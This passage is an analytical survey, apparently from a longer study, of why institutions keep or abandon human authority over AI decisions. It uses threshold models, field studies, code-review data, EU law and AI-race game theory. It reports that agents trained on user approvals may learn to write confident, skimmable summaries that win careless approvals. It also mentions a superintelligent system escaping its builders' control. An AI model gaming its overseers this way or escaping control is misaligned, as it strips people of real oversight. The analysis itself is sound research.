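The marriage model treats all families as alike, and the model of human authority used so far also treats its actors as alike. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) starts instead from the differences between people. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before she does. At that point, she begins to gain more than she loses by acting.

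Suppose ten banks have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where a bank's threshold is the number of other banks that must delegate lending decisions before it will. The bank with threshold 0 delegates first, which is enough for the bank with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the bank with threshold 2, and so on until all ten delegate. If the bank with threshold 3 had a threshold of 4 instead, the first three banks would still delegate, but every remaining bank would be waiting for at least four others. The cascade would stop at three banks, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

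Granovetter's example has 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. All 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot. He imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, though the two crowds are almost identical. He concluded that inferring people's dispositions from what the group ends up doing is risky.

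The share of people who act in the next period equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the share acting now. Granovetter wrote this as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share acting in period t and F(r) is the share with thresholds at or below r. The process stops when the share acting stays the same from one period to the next.

Real cascades may be less delicate than these examples. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let simulated people occasionally act before their threshold was met, or fail to act after it. A little randomness made outcomes less sensitive to a single missing threshold. Among the ten banks, if one bank delegated too early by mistake, it would bring the total to four and restart the cascade.

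### Differences can prevent a flip

In the model of human authority, thresholds follow from private gains. Suppose the insurers share the same matching benefit k but differ in g, perhaps because some handle simple car claims and others complicated injuries. An insurer delegates once the share of insurers that have delegated exceeds

½ − g/2k

With k = 3, an insurer that gains 1 from delegating waits until a third of insurers have delegated. An insurer that gains more than 3 delegates even if no others have, and one that loses 3 or more never delegates.

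Now let the average gain be 1 throughout, and spread the insurers' gains evenly over a narrow or a wide range:

| Private gains | Delegators in the end, starting from none | Delegators in the end, starting from all | Tipping point (share of delegators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exactly 1 | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| From 0 to 2 | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| From −5 to 7 | 67% | 67% | none |

Modest differences in how much insurers gain from delegating make the norm easier to topple, because the insurers that gain most go first and draw in the rest. Large differences remove the tipping point, because insurers with a lot to gain delegate whatever the others do, those with a lot to lose never delegate, and too few are left in between to keep a cascade going. If gains are evenly spread, a tipping point can exist only when every insurer's gain is less than k from the average.

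Every insurer in the bottom row still benefits from matching the others. If the average gain rises from 1 to 2, the share of delegators rises from 67 to 83 per cent, compared with a rise from 58 to 67 per cent if matching had no benefit. Matching therefore doubles the effect of cheaper AI, but the change is gradual and reverses if the gain falls back.

Novak (2020), in *Persistent norms and tipping points*, applied the same idea to genital cutting in Burkina Faso, using data on more than 27,000 women born over four and a half decades. Some communities had tipping points, while others had a stable mixture of families who cut and families who didn't. A community like those in Gezira can therefore stay mixed even if families care what their neighbours do, provided the families differ enough in other respects.

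Nobody can observe a family's threshold directly, but its choice puts a limit on what that threshold could be. In *Why Do Harmful Norms Persist?*, an account of an earlier version of the study, Novak reasons that if 60 per cent of girls in a daughter's local age group are cut, a family that cuts her must have a threshold of 60 per cent or less, and a family that doesn't must have one of at least 60 per cent. From many such limits, she estimated that the country's tipping point was a cutting rate between 70 and 95 per cent, below which the practice should keep declining. At any given local rate, girls with educated parents were 20 per cent less likely to be cut. The method assumes that each family has a threshold, so it can't show on its own that families respond to one another.

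### Why speed does not identify the game

Differences between actors also affect how fast restraint breaks down in a pure dilemma. Identical banks all delegate at their next review once g rises above zero, but banks with different gains delegate in order of gain, at a rate that depends on how close those gains are.

Suppose the banks ignore one another when deciding whether to delegate, their gains from delegating follow a bell curve, and steady improvement in AI systems raises every bank's gain by 1 a year. The number of years it takes for the share that delegates to rise from 10 to 90 per cent is then about 2.56 times the standard deviation of the gains. The rise takes about three months if the standard deviation is 0.1 and about five years if it is 2.

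| | Similar actors | Very different actors |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating pays whatever others do | All switch within one round of reviews | Switching spreads over years |
| Matching pays | The norm flips once enough actors have left | The mixture shifts gradually |

An observer who sees a sudden collapse can infer that the actors were probably similar or that the same shock hit them all, but not that they were matching each other. A slow decline doesn't rule out matching.

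Better evidence is available, but all of it requires a way to tell real human authority from nominal oversight. The henna in Gezira gave researchers evidence that did not depend on what parents chose to report. For a lender, comparable evidence might be how long officers spend on each file, how often they overrule the score, and whether they catch wrong recommendations an auditor has planted.

### Changing what others do while costs stay fixed

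Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021) point out in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* that a purely self-interested person's beliefs about others are irrelevant to her choice in a dilemma. If researchers change those beliefs without changing her costs, she should choose as she did before. Someone who cares about matching others or avoiding sanctions may choose differently.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2022), in *Masks, Cameras, and Social Pressure*, ran such a test in Oxford in early 2022, when face masks were no longer compulsory but still fairly common. Each of 646 participants entered a room to answer a question about lotteries in front of four experimenters, a randomly chosen number of whom wore masks. The share of participants wearing a mask was 20 per cent when no experimenter wore one and 49 per cent when all four did.

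People clearly responded to each other, but too weakly to create a tipping point in mask-wearing. A tipping point requires a response larger than the increase that caused it. The largest rise in mask-wearing was 12 percentage points, when the number of masked experimenters rose from three to four, which increased their share by 25 percentage points. Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that behaviour would settle at about 23 per cent wearing masks. In a second experiment, 1,114 people joined a video call on which a random number of experimenters had their cameras on. The same calculation showed camera use settling at about 37 per cent.

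The same kind of information can also push behaviour in opposite directions. Berger and colleagues describe a study in which researchers displayed the share of coffee sold in reusable mugs at two cafeterias. Sales in mugs rose at the cafeteria where they were already fairly common and fell at the one where they were rare. Customers would behave this way if they used mugs only when enough others did, and the share they required lay between the two cafeterias' levels.

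To run this test on human authority, a trade body could tell a random selection of lenders what share of their rivals really review loans, then record whether those lenders change their own reviews. Random selection is needed because lenders often delegate at the same time for reasons unrelated to what their rivals do, such as a price cut by a shared supplier. Lenders also learn from each other, so a manager who hears that half her rivals have delegated may conclude that the systems work well. That changes her estimate of g but is not evidence about k or s. Every lender in the experiment should therefore get the same evidence on the accuracy and cost of AI systems, and only the information about rivals should differ.

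### Looking for groups at the extremes

The Gezira study relied on clustering, but clustering alone can mislead in both directions. *Harmful Norms* (Congdon Fors, Isaksson and Lindskog, 2021) shows that any distribution of cutting rates can arise with or without social influence. Suppose g is 1 for every car insurer and −1 for every injury insurer, and no insurer cares about matching the others. All the car insurers will delegate and none of the injury insurers will, which produces clustering without social influence. The insurers whose gains ran from −5 to 7 do care about matching, yet they settle at an intermediate rate of delegation.

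Clusters may also lie some way from the extremes. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2020) divides a population into people who always act, people who never do, and people who act if enough others do. If a tenth of insurers would always delegate and a fifth never would, the share of delegators must lie between 10 and 80 per cent, but it could still jump from near one end of that range to near the other.

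Congdon Fors and colleagues solved part of the problem by comparing what people do with what they privately want. If mothers sometimes follow their neighbours against their own wishes, behaviour should be more extreme than preferences. For example, if 70 per cent of mothers in one community favour cutting and 30 per cent in another, social pressure might produce cutting rates of 90 and 10 per cent. In 34 surveys from 11 African countries, cutting was indeed more extreme than preferences in the pooled data and in most of the countries. After the researchers accounted for a mother's own view, the local cutting rate among her ethnic group still predicted whether her daughter was cut.

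They conclude that a family's decision to cut often depends on what other families do, even though cutting rates fit the strict version of the marriage model, with its sharp gap, in only a few countries. This is the best reconciliation of the Sudanese and West African results so far. Families influence each other, but in many places they also differ too much for the whole community to switch.

A comparable study of human authority would need to measure the rate of real review in many groups of institutions and ask managers confidentially what they would do if no other institution's choice affected theirs. Each group should consist of institutions that deal with each other or fear the same critics. For insurers, records of who settles claims with whom would identify these groups better than a list of firms by country, which could repeat the problem of the marriage pools.

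### Reversing the cause

The structures also respond differently to a temporary change in private gain. Suppose every institution has delegated at g = 1. AI systems then develop a serious fault, which lowers g to −1 for a few years until engineers fix it.

| Structure | While g is −1 | After g returns to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private gain only (k = 0, s = 0) | Institutions restore human authority | They delegate again |
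| Matching (k = 3, s = 0) | They go on delegating | They go on delegating |
| Sanctions (k = 0, s = 4) | They restore human authority | They keep it |

The last row assumes that customers and colleagues start punishing delegators again once human authority returns. If they do, observers can use a temporary fault to tell all three structures apart, which they can't do with a permanent improvement in AI.

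Large differences between actors weaken this test. The insurers with gains from −5 to 7 reverse course when the average gain reverses, despite their matching benefit of 3, so a reversal does not prove that matching is absent. A failure to reverse does not prove that matching is present either, because the cost of rehiring staff can also prevent a reversal.

The cause must also change for the whole group. *Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations* (Mittal, González-Novo López and colleagues, 2025) simulates people paid to adopt a new technology while their neighbours keep the old one. Some later switched back under their neighbours' influence, and those with many connections were especially exposed to it. If a government subsidised loan officers at five banks out of a hundred, those five banks might drop the officers when the subsidy ended, whether the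 banks were in a dilemma or a coordination game. Subsidies can also change the game. According to Berger and colleagues, payments may crowd out people's own motivation and leave their thresholds for cooperating higher than before.

The most useful events for studying human authority would be a long outage, a sharp rise in the price of AI services, or a temporary industry-wide legal ban. Researchers would need to know when each institution delegated and when it restored real review, how much the AI systems cost and how accurate they were at each stage, and how much it cost to recruit reviewers.

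### Asking about hypothetical peers

People can also describe their conditional preferences directly. Students in Zurich did this for a public-goods game when they filled in contribution tables for Fischbacher and Gächter. A similar table for lenders would record whether a manager would keep human review if none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of her rivals did, given a stated saving from automation. A manager in a dilemma would give the same answer on every line. If another manager's answer changes at some line, that line is her threshold. Answers from enough managers would show whether the industry has a tipping point.

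People may not know what they would do, an objection Rasooly and Rozzi raise to studies that ask about masks. They add that imitation may be partly unconscious. The Zurich experiment gave participants' answers real consequences. A trade body could do the same for managers' answers by collecting binding pledges from banks, each promising to keep its loan officers if at least a certain share of the others do.

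It also helps to record people's actual expectations. In *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025) asked 5,163 adults in nine neighbouring areas whether they would want cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and what they thought others wanted. Only 6.3 per cent wanted it, ranging from 1.4 to 12.1 per cent by area. Of those who did, 78 per cent expected others to disapprove if a local family arranged it, so their preference evidently did not depend on thinking that the community approved. People were nevertheless more likely to favour cutting if those they chatted with, respected or borrowed money from also favoured it.

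Myers and colleagues take the low support as evidence against a coordination norm. But support could equally be low because such a norm has collapsed, since 90 per cent of married women interviewed in the same population in 2010 had undergone cutting. Direct questions may also understate support for an illegal practice. A 2016 survey there that used indirect questions put support at 22 per cent.

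Bank managers have similar reasons to say that they value human judgement, so a survey on human authority should use indirect questions too. It should also ask each manager whether she would still keep her loan officers if nobody outside the bank could find out. If she would delegate to AI in secret but not in public, sanctions are restraining her. If she would keep her loan officers even when nobody could find out, as long as her rivals kept theirs, she either gains from doing what they do or feels bound by the norm. Asking what it would cost the bank to delegate alone could help to separate these two explanations.

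## What organisations gain and lose by keeping humans in charge

Suppose a lender's AI system recommends a decision on every loan application, and a loan officer then reviews the file at a cost of €15. A wrong decision costs the lender €500 on average. Her review pays for itself if, in every 100 files, she corrects at least three more mistakes than she introduces. Let w be the cost of a review, c the cost of a mistake, and a the share of decisions she puts right minus the share she spoils. The lender's private gain from delegating a decision is then

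g = w − ac

Experiments give some idea of a, and workplace records give some idea of w. There is less evidence on the matching benefit k, and the sanction s increasingly depends on legislation.

### Whether the human improves the decision

To find out whether people are worth keeping, researchers have to compare people using AI with AI working alone. Comparing them with people working without AI shows only whether the AI is worth using. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which pools the results of many experiments, makes both comparisons. In 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations on average. Only 171 results also covered AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The same team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern.

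*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) divides the 2024 data, which came from 106 experiments, by whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. As AI systems improve, they outperform people on more tasks, and *Humanwashing* (2026) warns that better models may therefore lead to poorer results from human-AI teams.

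*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, the human-AI team 69 per cent and the human alone 55 per cent. If the lender's figures were the same, keeping a human involved would lower accuracy by 4 percentage points (a = −0.04). Delegating to the AI would then gain the lender €35 per decision (g), with €20 from fewer mistakes and €15 from saved wages.

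These averages conceal wide variation between experiments. In *AutoAnalysis*, real differences rather than chance account for more than 90 per cent of it. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), empirical research on oversight has relied mostly on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Such tasks rarely include the disasters reviewers are there to prevent. Suppose one application in 1,000 leads to a mistake that costs €100,000, and the officer catches half of these. She then saves €50 per file on average, which outweighs the €35 even though she makes ordinary decisions worse. An experiment with a few hundred decisions would probably never include such a case.

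For a public body, the loss from a mistake also depends on who bears it. A welfare office that wrongly stops someone's benefit may lose very little itself, so c, its own loss from the mistake, is small. Delegating can then save the office money even when human review would benefit claimants by much more than it costs.

### What review costs when output grows

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that colleagues normally review before they take effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

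The company came close to doubling output per engineer after ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
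| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review grew ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with a commented human review rose from about 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more real reviewing than before. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the extra output but not the growth in unreviewed changes.

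Reviewing also became slower. After the announcement, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to completion. Since w includes waiting, faster AI can raise w even when the reviewer is the same. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found more comments but no extra rounds.

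Quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes developers later undid fell slightly, and after an AI-written change, the same author was no more likely to fix a bug next than to add a feature. If the code was as good as before, the missing reviews had been preventing few mistakes, so a was small. But these measures miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company also had unlimited AI budgets, so others may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on reviewers.

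### More agents, but no more firms reporting profits from AI

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey for the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people at organisations of all sizes. It asked about AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps of work themselves. Among respondents from firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said their firm was scaling agents, up from 27 per cent the year before. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent. Although 80 per cent of all respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, the share who attributed any operating profit to AI stayed at 37 per cent. If delegation paid well, that share should have risen as AI spread.

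Some of the missing profit suggests that g is smaller than enthusiasts assume. About a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Savings on wages were also modest. Only 14 per cent said AI had helped to shrink their workforce over the past year, compared with the 32 per cent who had expected this in the previous survey. He and colleagues also cite a public-sector study of AI coding tools that found no significant change in productivity.

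But flat profits don't show that g is zero, because a prisoner's dilemma could produce them too. If every bank automates its lending and competition passes the savings on to borrowers, profits return to their original level, but a bank that kept its loan officers would now make a loss. Estimating g requires comparing similar firms at the same date, some that have delegated and some that haven't. The survey instead compares one year with the next, and it counts an agent that drafts reports for a loan officer the same as one that approves the loans.

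About 6 per cent of respondents attributed at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant. Their organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions, and were also more likely to have decided when an AI output needs human validation. The evidence is modest, because there were only 92 such respondents and cause can't be separated from effect. But it suggests that g is positive for some decisions and negative for others within the same firm, in which case a norm could erode one type of decision at a time.

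### Whether partners reward matching

Slow human approval can cost a firm money without giving it a reason to match what other firms do. If a day's delay costs a wholesaler €100 however many of its rivals have automated, the €100 belongs in g. It belongs in k only if it grows as others delegate. For example, a wholesaler whose buyers must approve each purchase loses more with every supplier whose AI system starts making offers that expire after ten seconds. He et al. observed the delay inside one company, where code arrived faster than people could review it. This shows how such a penalty could arise between companies, but doesn't estimate its size.

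Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, had 2,905 people play five two-person games for money, including a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of pure coordination. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide on behalf of one player, who still received the winnings. Players who knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner were less generous, trusting and cooperative, and average expected earnings fell by 6 per cent. In the coordination game, the share of players who picked the most popular option fell from 64 to 57 per cent, which made it harder for players to match each other's choices.

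A firm that keeps human authority might therefore get better treatment from partners who are people, and lose that advantage as those partners delegate too. This advantage would be part of k. But the experiment never paired two AI systems, so it can't show whether delegators do better with other delegators. Players also treated a partner about the same whether she had chosen to delegate her decision to ChatGPT or a random draw had assigned it, so they seem to have been reacting to the machine rather than punishing the choice.

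Players who could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved much as they did towards people, so hiding the delegation removed its disadvantage. Their partners delegated in 42 per cent of cases when nobody could see it, compared with 38 per cent when it was visible. The players were anonymous, the sums at stake were small and the version of ChatGPT was an early one, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a bank's customers would behave today.

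### Legal duties and liability

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those that score borrowers, so that people can oversee them effectively. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the requirements: overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and override or reverse them. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Most of Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do. It requires people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, where two people must do so separately. A lender could therefore satisfy much of Article 14 with an officer who is able to overrule the score but never does.

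The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay could matter because, if the norm collapses before the duties begin, restoring it will take a much larger fine than preserving it would have. In the earlier example, the banks have s = 4 and g has risen to 4.2. While all of them keep their officers, a fine of just over 0.2 is enough to stop the first from delegating. Once all have delegated, no informal sanction remains, so the fine would have to exceed 4.2, which is 21 times as large.

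California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone is narrower than other rules about decisions made "solely" by AI, but it has the same loophole, since a manager could sign every dismissal the system proposes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution. A ban on AI decisions still allows AI recommendations, a gap that the European court partly closed for credit scores.

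Liability affects both g and s. A lender that must compensate a wrongly rejected borrower pays whether a person or an AI system made the mistake, so this cost is part of c. But courts that judge negligence often compare a defendant's care with normal practice in its trade. A lender that doesn't review files may look careless while most others do, but may look normal once few do. This part of liability weakens as keepers leave, as s does in the model, and can create a tipping point. It could even reverse if AI systems became clearly more accurate. A court might then find it careless to let a loan officer overrule one, which would give lenders a legal reason to delegate because others had.

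A public body such as a welfare office has no rivals that could put it out of business, so it can keep human review at a cost that would ruin a lender. Its choice depends mainly on rules and budgets. An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) who worked on defence surveillance described a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do. While it lasts, such a rule leaves no tipping point, like a permanent fine larger than g. But a single decision could end the norm abruptly, because a legislature can repeal the rule or an official can waive it, as the US Department of Homeland Security now allows for its own limits on AI.

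### How supervising AI can wear out the supervisor

The officer's contribution, a, depends on her skill and attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents erodes both. An agent works through many steps, produces more material than anyone can read, and keeps asking its user for permission to continue. The user gets used to approving and stops looking closely. Because she does less of the work herself, she also loses the practice she needs to spot mistakes. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when she has to take over, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983.

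Experienced developers already take such shortcuts. Some treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If the agent's developers use approvals as a sign of good work when training it, an approval from a tired user rewards the agent for whatever she accepted without reading. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which lead to more careless approvals.

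The loss of skill can raise g even if the technology stays the same. Suppose the loan officer at first corrects a net 5 per cent of decisions, and this share falls by a fifth each year because she does less of the work herself.

| Years of supervising | Net share of decisions she corrects | Value of her corrections per file | g per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | €25.00 | −€10.00 |
| 1 | 4.0% | €20.00 | −€5.00 |
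| 2 | 3.2% | €16.00 | −€1.00 |
| 3 | 2.6% | €12.80 | +€2.20 |

During the third year, doing without the officer becomes cheaper, although the AI system is no better, her pay is the same and mistakes cost no more. If the system later gets worse, the lender can't simply return to the conditions in the first row, because the officer would have to relearn her job.

The rate of decline in this example is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into earlier kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own difficulties, and early studies of chatbot users. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions she has to follow as they happen. That explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people will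 fail to do it. They also doubt that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because reading these takes the same attention that supervision wears down.

Some of their remedies would slow the decline directly. Officers could record their own view before they see the AI's, decide cases without it for part of each week, or take turns at supervising. Managers could plant mistakes to see whether anyone catches them, and ensure reviewers don't benefit from approving. These measures all raise w. In the example, the lender could afford to spend up to €10 more per file if this kept the officer's contribution at 5 per cent.

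A lender whose officers no longer add anything can also keep them only to sign. This nominal oversight is in effect delegation, and it can be profitable when open delegation is not. Let h be the cost of the signature and q the chance that outsiders notice that nobody is really reviewing. With k = 0, a lender that delegates openly gains g − sx compared with one that keeps real authority, and a lender with nominal oversight gains g − h − qsx. Suppose g = 3, s = 4, h = 1 and q = ¼. When all the other lenders keep real authority, open delegation loses 1 and nominal oversight gains 1. Nominal oversight remains more profitable than open delegation until fewer than a third of lenders keep real authority. The industry could therefore delegate most of its decisions before any lender did so openly.

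*Humanwashing* names the practice and argues that the phrase "human in the loop" has become too vague to guarantee anything. It is still hard to measure how common the practice is. In the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of human-reviewed pull requests approved without a comment grew from about 56 per cent to about 70 per cent. That share is an upper limit on nominal oversight among those reviews, because a careful reviewer may also have nothing to add.

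### A dilemma over checking and a convention over disclosure

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models people who can either check an AI system's output when the stakes require it or pass it on with little scrutiny. It treats this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in the same order as in the earlier table for two institutions. Checking corresponds to keeping human authority, and the shared harm is the spread of unchecked mistakes.

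Hila treats disclosure as a coordination game. Members of a small team can agree to say where they have used AI and to keep a record of their sources, or they can skip both. These numbers fit the order of payoffs he assumes:

| | B discloses | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A does not** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both prefer mutual disclosure, and with these numbers A should disclose if she thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Hila expects small teams to achieve mutual disclosure because their members want the same result and can discuss how to reach it. In a large society, talk has less effect, and he looks to institutions to change the payoffs with audits, penalties and disclosure rules.

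He also describes how people who would rather check can end up delegating. The benefit to each person who delegates, when n people do, is

U = P(n)/C + rn

P is the quality of the results, C the effort they take, and r the gain from using the same method as each additional person. The last term resembles the matching benefit k. Hila assumes that quality falls as more people delegate, because mistakes spread and people lose the ability to spot them. If quality falls slowly enough, the gain from matching hides the damage. If it falls quickly, everyone who delegates does worse over time, but may still do better than someone who checks everything alone.

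Hila assumes the order of all these payoffs and measures none of them. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) list the effect of incentives on delegation over time as an open question in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. The experiment by Dvorak and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the disclosure game in particular. Hila assumes that someone who hides her use of AI from a partner who discloses does worse than if she had disclosed too. In the experiment, people cooperated less when they could see that a partner used AI, and cooperated normally when they could not tell. If customers behave the same way, a firm that delegates does better by hiding it, whatever its rivals disclose. Disclosure would then be a second prisoner's dilemma, and a voluntary code would fail without audits.

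### The four tests on existing data

Most adoption figures measure AI use, which reveals little about who makes the final decision. For example, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that only 1 per cent of the developers surveyed had no experience of using AI in code review, and 79 per cent used it to understand changes or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 per cent had it draft comments with a human involved in the process. Only 13 to 23 per cent let it comment autonomously, and even an autonomous comment doesn't approve a change.

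The first test changes what people believe about others while their costs stay fixed. No trade body seems to have tried this with lenders or insurers. Dvorak and colleagues came closest. Their players generally expected others to delegate, yet when they couldn't see whether a partner had done so, they cooperated as much as with a known human. This suggests that believing others delegate may have little effect. However, the result concerns how people treat a partner, and the test would need to show whether they delegate more themselves.

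*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80 per cent of changes without detectable AI involvement had a formal review by a human other than the author. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes, and below 30 per cent for contributors who run fleets of agents.

The people who adopted fleets seem to have cared less about review already, which may be why the two groups look as if they have opposite norms. The fleet operators' review rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before any AI use that the researchers could detect. One would expect this if g differed between people and nobody was matching anyone else. The gap between AI-written and other changes also disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors probably account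 for it. The fleet operators' review rate did later fall by at least 20 percentage points, but the data can't show whether cheaper agents caused this or whether operators were copying each other.

Seeing the cause reversed would be more informative, and rising AI bills may already be reversing it. The McKinsey survey found that the firms benefiting most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents. If g has fallen at those firms and they are not matching anyone else's practice, some should be restoring human review. The survey didn't cover this, but company records like those He and colleagues used would show whether they are.

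Managers have also said what would make them give up human control. Participants in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected to move towards supervising from outside the loop. One participant from the energy industry said that people could step back gradually once the company had gained confidence in the system. This condition concerns g, and the participant did not mention what competitors were doing. A few interviews can't establish that competitors don't matter, since people may leave out an influence they take for granted.

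In the much larger survey for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers at 1,359 firms rated from 1 to 5 how important it would be for a human to critically review AI-generated results. Their answers show how much they value review under whatever conditions they had in mind, but not whether their support depends on what competitors do. Researchers could test this by asking again, telling each manager to suppose that none, half or all of her competitors had stopped reviewing, and checking whether her answers change.

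## Whether AI developers and states face a dilemma or a problem of trust

A lender among thousands can ignore its own effect on public confidence, so the shared benefit b does not affect its decision. But only a handful of companies and perhaps two states lead the race to build advanced AI, and any one of them might cause a disaster that harms all the others. Analysts disagree about whether these actors are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

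Most of this debate is about how fast to build AI systems, a separate question from whether people or machines make the decisions. But the same companies and governments face both choices under the same competitive pressure, and the race models show which payoffs matter.

### The payoff that separates the two readings

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the US research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. If being first is worth more than the perceived risk of acceleration, the countries tend to accelerate and can get stuck in a race that both would be better off leaving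 together. If the perceived risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Because the model treats AGI as certain to be built, an agreement can make its development more careful but can't prevent it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against an American crash programme to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far better than people at nearly every mental task. They accept its advocates' assumptions that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. But they argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project's data centres before the work is finished. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it, if that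 state lost control. And if the project succeeded, the few people controlling the system could overpower their own government.

In both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, a state should race if its rival is racing. If the rival holds back, the state gains by racing alone in a prisoner's dilemma but does better by holding back too in a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (Their table swaps these last two numbers, which would make restraint the better choice in every case and contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They therefore believe an agreement could work even if inspectors sometimes missed a violation.

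*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on an internet forum, reduces the disagreement to one formula. Let V be the value of winning with a system that stays under control, H the harm of a catastrophe, and p the probability that whoever builds ASI loses control of it. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A state that builds alone can expect (1 − p)V − pH, which is less than 0 when

p > V/(V + H)

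If a catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good, p must exceed 50 per cent for restraint to be the best reply to restraint. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out the harm of losing to a rival because it assumes the rival isn't racing. People who say that the United States must race because a Chinese victory would be terrible are giving a reason to doubt China's restraint, and that doubt matters in a trust dilemma too.

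The formula also depends on whose payoffs go into it. A reader commenting on the essay points out that a leader who hopes ASI will cure ageing may see rapid development as the difference between dying and living almost for ever. V could be much larger for that leader than for the country. Concentrated power, the third danger in *The Manhattan Trap*, raises a similar problem because it threatens citizens but may count as a benefit to the person who expects to hold it.

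Whether shared danger creates a trust dilemma depends on how much of the damage each actor causes. In the simple model of human authority, each actor who leaves does an equal part of the damage, and a large group is in a prisoner's dilemma when b is greater than g. But if one reckless developer is enough to cause the whole disaster, the first to race destroys all of b, and later racers do no further damage. The net gain from racing is then g − b if all the others hold back, and g if anyone else is already racing. This is a trust dilemma whenever b is greater than g, even with no sanctions.

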